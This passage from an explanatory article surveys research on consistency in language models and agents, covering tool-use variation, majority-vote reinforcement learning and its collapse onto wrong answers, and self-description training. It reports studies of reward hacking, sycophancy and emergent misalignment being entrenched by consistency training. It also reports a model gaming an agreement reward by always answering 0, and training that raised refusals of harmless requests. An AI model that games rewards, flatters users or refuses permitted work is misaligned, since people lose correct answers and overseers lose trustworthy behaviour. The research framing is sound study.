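When a model used similar sequences of tools each time it ran a task, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for other combinations of model and task. The similarity of the arguments it gave the tools had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan concludes that varying the arguments is mostly harmless and that an operator could monitor an agent by checking its choice of tools. Difficulty may explain part of the link between consistent tool use and success, since hard or vague tasks could make agents both less consistent and less accurate.

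Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is weak evidence that long runs diverge early, because even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which left few later steps where a first difference could occur.

Differences in arguments mattered in the hospital tasks, because an agent that always calls the ordering tool could still request a different dose each time. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order on 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, the orders differed in a medical detail such as the dose, the recorded value or the substance to be tested.

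The benchmark's score missed much of this variation. On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed even though their orders differed. Any measure based only on success and failure, including the score that Rabanser and colleagues use, counts those runs as perfectly consistent.

Temperature had a large effect here. Two runs of Llama-3.1-8B placed different orders 33% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 78% of the time at 0.7. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 8% to 29%. These rates cover only tasks on which the model placed an order in at least one run, and that set of tasks changed with temperature. Both models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply more widely.

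### Easy questions and repeated chances to fail

Agents depend on many simple skills, such as counting items or reading a label in an image. *Humanity's First Exam* tests these skills through single questions, without tools. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

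| Model, on *Humanity's First Exam* | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries at one question | Right on some of four tries but not all | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 13.1% | 41.6% |
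| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

(The fourth column is the difference between the published rates for at least one success in four tries and for four successes.)

The best models vary very little when they answer an identical question again. On average, the top five got a single try right 97% of the time and all four tries at one question right 95.5% of the time. The rate fell to 86% when they also had to answer the other three variants correctly. If results on the four questions were independent, a rate of 95.5% on each would give 83% on all four.

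Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, for example misjudging a position or miscounting objects.

These rates would probably be higher on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so they had no part in that selection. Individual human testers working without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time.

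The researchers tested the model without agents so that the results would reflect the model alone. Their figures still suggest why a long task can fail when each part looks easy. An agent that needs four simple skills, each reliable 95.5% of the time, must get all four right, as in the strict score, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Like the comparisons of model size, these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol differ in generation as well as ability. Qwen3-32B differs from the commercial research agents in size, age and training data.

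Rabanser and colleagues tested both reasoning models and other models. Comparing the two groups is the closest available test of reinforcement learning's effect on consistency, because developers usually train reasoning models with it. But the groups also ran at different temperatures and differed in other ways. Rabanser and colleagues note that companies keep their training methods private, and call for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model.

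Yagubyan suggests that fine-tuning explains why agents choose tools more consistently than arguments. Training examples may repeat the same sequence of tools many times with different names and dates, so the model learns the sequence more firmly. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment included only finished models.

As with moral choices, we lack a test of the same model before and after the training stage in question. For agents, such a test would need to compare actions as well as success. Otherwise, an agent that went from failing every task to solving half of them would seem less consistent, even if its actions had varied just as much before training.

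## Can a model be trained for consistency itself, and at what cost?

Ordinary reinforcement learning already trains a model to be consistent in whether it succeeds. If a check scores each run as pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the reward has variance p(1 − p), and two independent runs have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). Both are zero for the best possible policy, which passes every time. But this training works only for tasks that developers can check, and progress slows before p reaches 1.

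Developers can also reward a model for giving consistent answers, without knowing which answer is right. This is cheaper and can work surprisingly well, but it has led some models to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Lost training signal near perfect success

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response passes. If each response passes with probability 0.99, this happens in 92% of groups of eight (0.99⁸). The remaining 1% failure rate can still matter. An agent that must complete 50 steps in a row, each with a 99% chance of success, finishes its task only 61% of the time.

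The occasional group with a failure doesn't make up for the groups without one. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that the size of the average update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the average update is a fifth of its size at p = 0.5.

Groups in which every response fails provide no signal either. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that in an ordinary GRPO run on the MATH problems with groups of eight, rewards within the group were identical at 54% of steps early in training and 62% late. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 190 problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 tries. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the updates. Verma advises developers to log the share of groups with identical rewards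 from the first step, because learning can stop while the dashboard looks normal.

The simplest remedy is to skip unanimous groups, as DAPO does. This saves compute but leaves rare failures uncorrected. Larger groups catch more of these failures, but nearly all their other responses are redundant successes. With a success rate of p = 0.99, a group of 64 responses contains at least one failure 47% of the time.

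Kim and colleagues instead trained a model to continue from its own mistakes. They sampled 128 responses to each of 7,500 MATH problems from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and found 2,147 problems with one to seven wrong responses. For each of these problems, they cut off one wrong response at a point from which the model still reached the correct answer about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems raised accuracy to only 40.7%, while training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0%.

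The training also made the model's final answer depend less on how a response began. On 131 test problems, the original model was right 70% of the time when it continued from the first 30% of a correct response, and 38% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong one. Training narrowed this gap from 32 percentage points to 19. That should help runs with different openings reach the same answer, but part of the narrowing came from making less use of a good start. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often runs agreed, and tested only one small model. The method also can't use the 2,455 problems on which the model never failed in 128 tries.

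### Does steadiness carry over to new tasks?

Jin and colleagues found that after training on mathematics, entropy fell further on prompts resembling the training data (AIME 2024) than on others (IF-Eval, the test of formatting instructions). This is weak evidence about decisions, because the entropy they measured is the model's uncertainty about the words of the question itself, and it barely correlated with how often the model answered that question correctly.

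Their accuracy figures are more useful. The table compares the model before and after training on the full dataset. The last column is average accuracy divided by the share of questions solved at least once, calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark, in the tests by Jin and colleagues | One response right | At least 1 of 64 right | Average success on questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
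| MATH500 | 44% → 78% | 96% → 97% | 46% → 81% |
| AIME 2024 | 10% → 29% | 60% → 63% | 17% → 45% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 4% → 8% | 30% → 33% | 12% → 23% |
| IF-Eval (formatting instructions) | 23% → 30% | 80% → 73% | 28% → 41% |

Training on mathematics also made the model more reliable at the other tasks, but by less. On IF-Eval, it may have made runs disagree more often, because the success rate rose from 28% to 41%, which is closer to an even split. If every solved question were equally hard, the chance that two runs on one of those questions would differ in success would have risen from 0.40 to 0.49 on IF-Eval and fallen from 0.50 to 0.31 on MATH500. A developer who wants steady decisions on loan applications therefore shouldn't count on training on mathematics to produce them.

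### Rewarding the majority answer

The most direct way to train a model to give the same answer across runs is to reward each response for matching the others. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question, treated the most common answer as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest. They trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without using the correct answers. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

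This reward reinforces whichever answer is already most common. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 10% of the time. With 64 responses, the first wrong answer wins almost every vote, so training makes it more likely. Disagreement falls from 0.54 to zero and accuracy from 30% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the most common answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

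GRPO also penalizes dissent more heavily as agreement grows. If seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven has an advantage of only +0.38, while the dissenter has −2.65. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that these growing penalties drive entropy collapse. When consensus is weak, a few matching mistakes can have a large effect. If only three of eight responses share an answer and the others all differ, each of the three has an advantage of +1.29. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the positive reward unless the most common answer has enough support and a clear lead over the next.

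### Why wrong votes can still help

The proof treats each question separately, but a real update changes parameters that all questions share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with correct answers and once with majority votes, using 256 problems per update. In measurements on similar models with smaller batches, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

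A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction, and in these experiments they mostly cancelled out. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the overall update pushed the model toward the correct answer on 82% of them.

To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues also corrupted correct labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a common rule, based on response length, reduced the update's alignment with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 30%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. So majority-vote training should be most dangerous when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, such as from a widespread misconception.

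After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model had also corrected some of its majority answers, which the simple argument rules out. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were deliberately included in the training, 66 originally had a wrong majority answer. After training, 13 of those 66 had a right one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

But that description still fits most of the gain. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single response by 24 percentage points and the accuracy of a 64-response vote by only 3. Rewarding correct answers instead raised them by 26 and 10 points. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reward give nearly the same update at each step but produce different models.

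### What happens when training continues

In short experiments, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive updates were already adding up slightly faster than chance would produce. In longer runs, performance often declines. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the original model, particularly on whether its confidence matched its correctness.

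The collapse can be worse than the simple argument implies. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. All its runs agreed, so it earned the full reward. Before training, 0 was probably not the most common answer to that question, but the model had settled on it because it was easy to agree on. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same failure and finds that training is more stable when the reward compares answers across rephrased versions of a question.

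He and colleagues found that training on a small set of questions avoids collapse, even if the model's initial preference is wrong on every one. Wilson and colleagues would expect the opposite, since repeating the same questions gives errors time to accumulate. It may be that the model's sampled answers to each question in a small set soon all agree, so the reward provides no signal and training stops changing the model before it can do damage elsewhere.

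*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that majority-vote training will help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single response. That advantage necessarily disappears as runs come to agree, so training removes the source of its own improvement. The method also continues to reward wrong answers. *TRUER* (2026) reports that 82% of the reward errors in the final part of a training run on MATH500 were rewards for wrong answers rather than missing rewards for right ones.

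An outside check can break this cycle. *JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer, and rewards that answer only if a proof checker verifies it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct a popular wrong answer before its share of the votes can grow. Training on votes is attractive mainly because it needs only the model's own responses, and both approaches give up some of that advantage.

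### Agreement within one response

Some rewards for consistency compare parts of a single response, and developers can combine them with a reward for correctness.

In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions about images. They cut off a response partway, added slight noise to the image, and sampled several ways to finish. The model received a larger bonus when these continuations reached fewer different answers. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 7.7 percentage points with one reinforcement-learning algorithm but by only 0.9 with GRPO. The bonus rewards agreement among continuations of the same opening, so it wouldn't necessarily increase agreement among responses that begin differently.

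*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement between a response's reasoning and its final answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning can damage this kind of consistency. In a pilot study on law-exam questions, it raised the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option from 7% to 31%, even as accuracy improved. In the main experiment, 69% of responses were consistent after ordinary training and 94% after training with the new method, which also restructured the questions and the format of the reasoning. With the new method, accuracy was 2 points lower in law and nearly 3 points higher in medicine. A model could still score perfectly on this measure while arguing for a different option in each run.

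### Matching behavior to the model's own account of it

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model so that what it says about its behavior matches what it does. They ask the model separately to describe how it handles a type of request and to respond to a particular request of that type. A score φ measures how well the description fits the response, and training maximizes its average:

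E[φ(description, response)].

Developers can update the descriptions, the behavior or both.

The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce flips for all of them but told it the probabilities of only half. They then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fit its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between its stated probabilities and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

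The second experiment concerned refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote rules about which requests it would refuse, and Gemini used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training on the descriptions alone. After training, it still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

Training the behavior instead reduced the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless conversations from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues call this a small shift, but it could matter to a company whose customers make mostly ordinary requests. Updating both sides resulted in an attack success rate of 3.5%.

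A model can match its own description in useless ways. It could say that it refuses every request and then refuse them all, or adopt a rule as vague as "be safe". To prevent this, Pres and colleagues needed to add a reward for engaging with requests, continue instruction training and use a panel of judges with different views.

None of this directly targets run-to-run agreement. A model that flips heads half the time and describes this accurately scores as well as possible, even though two flips disagree half the time. Training the model's behavior on the coin experiment's score would destroy this match between description and behavior. If the stated probability of heads is 0.7, each head scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, and each tail −1.20, so the best policy is to produce only heads. Pres and colleagues avoided this by updating only the descriptions in that experiment. For refusals, a clear rule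 probably makes repeated decisions agree more, but they didn't measure this.

### Consistent misbehavior

Consistency training can also reinforce bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- Emergent misalignment means broadly harmful behavior that follows from narrow training, for example on risky financial advice.
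- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five fine-tune the model on its own outputs after choosing or revising them. In four of these, the model keeps its most confident response out of three, keeps only answers that match across formats, improves its own draft, or scores itself. In the fifth, another model picks the best of several differently generated responses. The last two use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a misleading cue. One trains the model to give the same output to both prompts, and the other trains its internal activations to match.

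| Behavior, in the tests by Africa and Mani | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change, matching outputs | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

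Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes fragile behaviors and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic responses all followed much the same pattern of praise and confirmation, while the reward hacks varied widely. Their account applies the argument about the most common answer to a type of behavior instead of a single question. It also explains why earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with the same paired-prompt methods. Training copied good behavior in the earlier models, which usually behaved well on the prompt without the cue, but it copied sycophancy in Africa and Mani's models because they had already learned to be sycophantic.

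Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base versions of Llama 3.1, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute this protection to RLHF, but RLHF offered little protection against the other behaviors, and a developer who applies consistency training before RLHF wouldn't have it.

The cause isn't settled. When the models trained on their own most likely response, with no selection, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs but sycophancy didn't rise. This suggests that retraining on the model's own text reduces reward hacking, while choosing or revising responses increases sycophancy. But the responses the methods scored highest were generally no more misaligned than the others, so it isn't clear how selection would increase sycophancy.

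Because the researchers induced the misbehavior deliberately, the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary models. Scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a reason to test for safety again after consistency training.

### When variation is worth keeping

A model still in training needs variation because reinforcement learning can only reward a good response if the model produces it. If the right answer comes up once in 100 tries, 15% of 16-response groups contain it, but only 0.16% do if earlier training has reduced that rate to once in 10,000. Jin and colleagues found that making more updates per batch, which speeds up entropy collapse, also lowered the average share of questions solved at least once in 64 tries. It makes sense to keep entropy up during training and narrow the output afterwards,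 for example by lowering the temperature.

Voting also depends on variation between runs. Losing that variation does little harm when the model reliably gives the right answer, because a single run is then as good as a vote. But a lender that sends 5–4 decisions to a loan officer can no longer identify those close cases if training has made every vote 9–0.

Finally, sometimes neither option is better. Suppose two equally qualified people apply for one grant, and a model picks the person listed first 52% of the time. Rewarding the model for giving the same answer each time would tend to turn that slight preference into a fixed rule, and the order of the list would then decide every such case. It would be fairer for the model to report a tie and for the organization to draw lots. If the organization records the result with the application, it can repeat the decision later without training the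 model to prefer one applicant.
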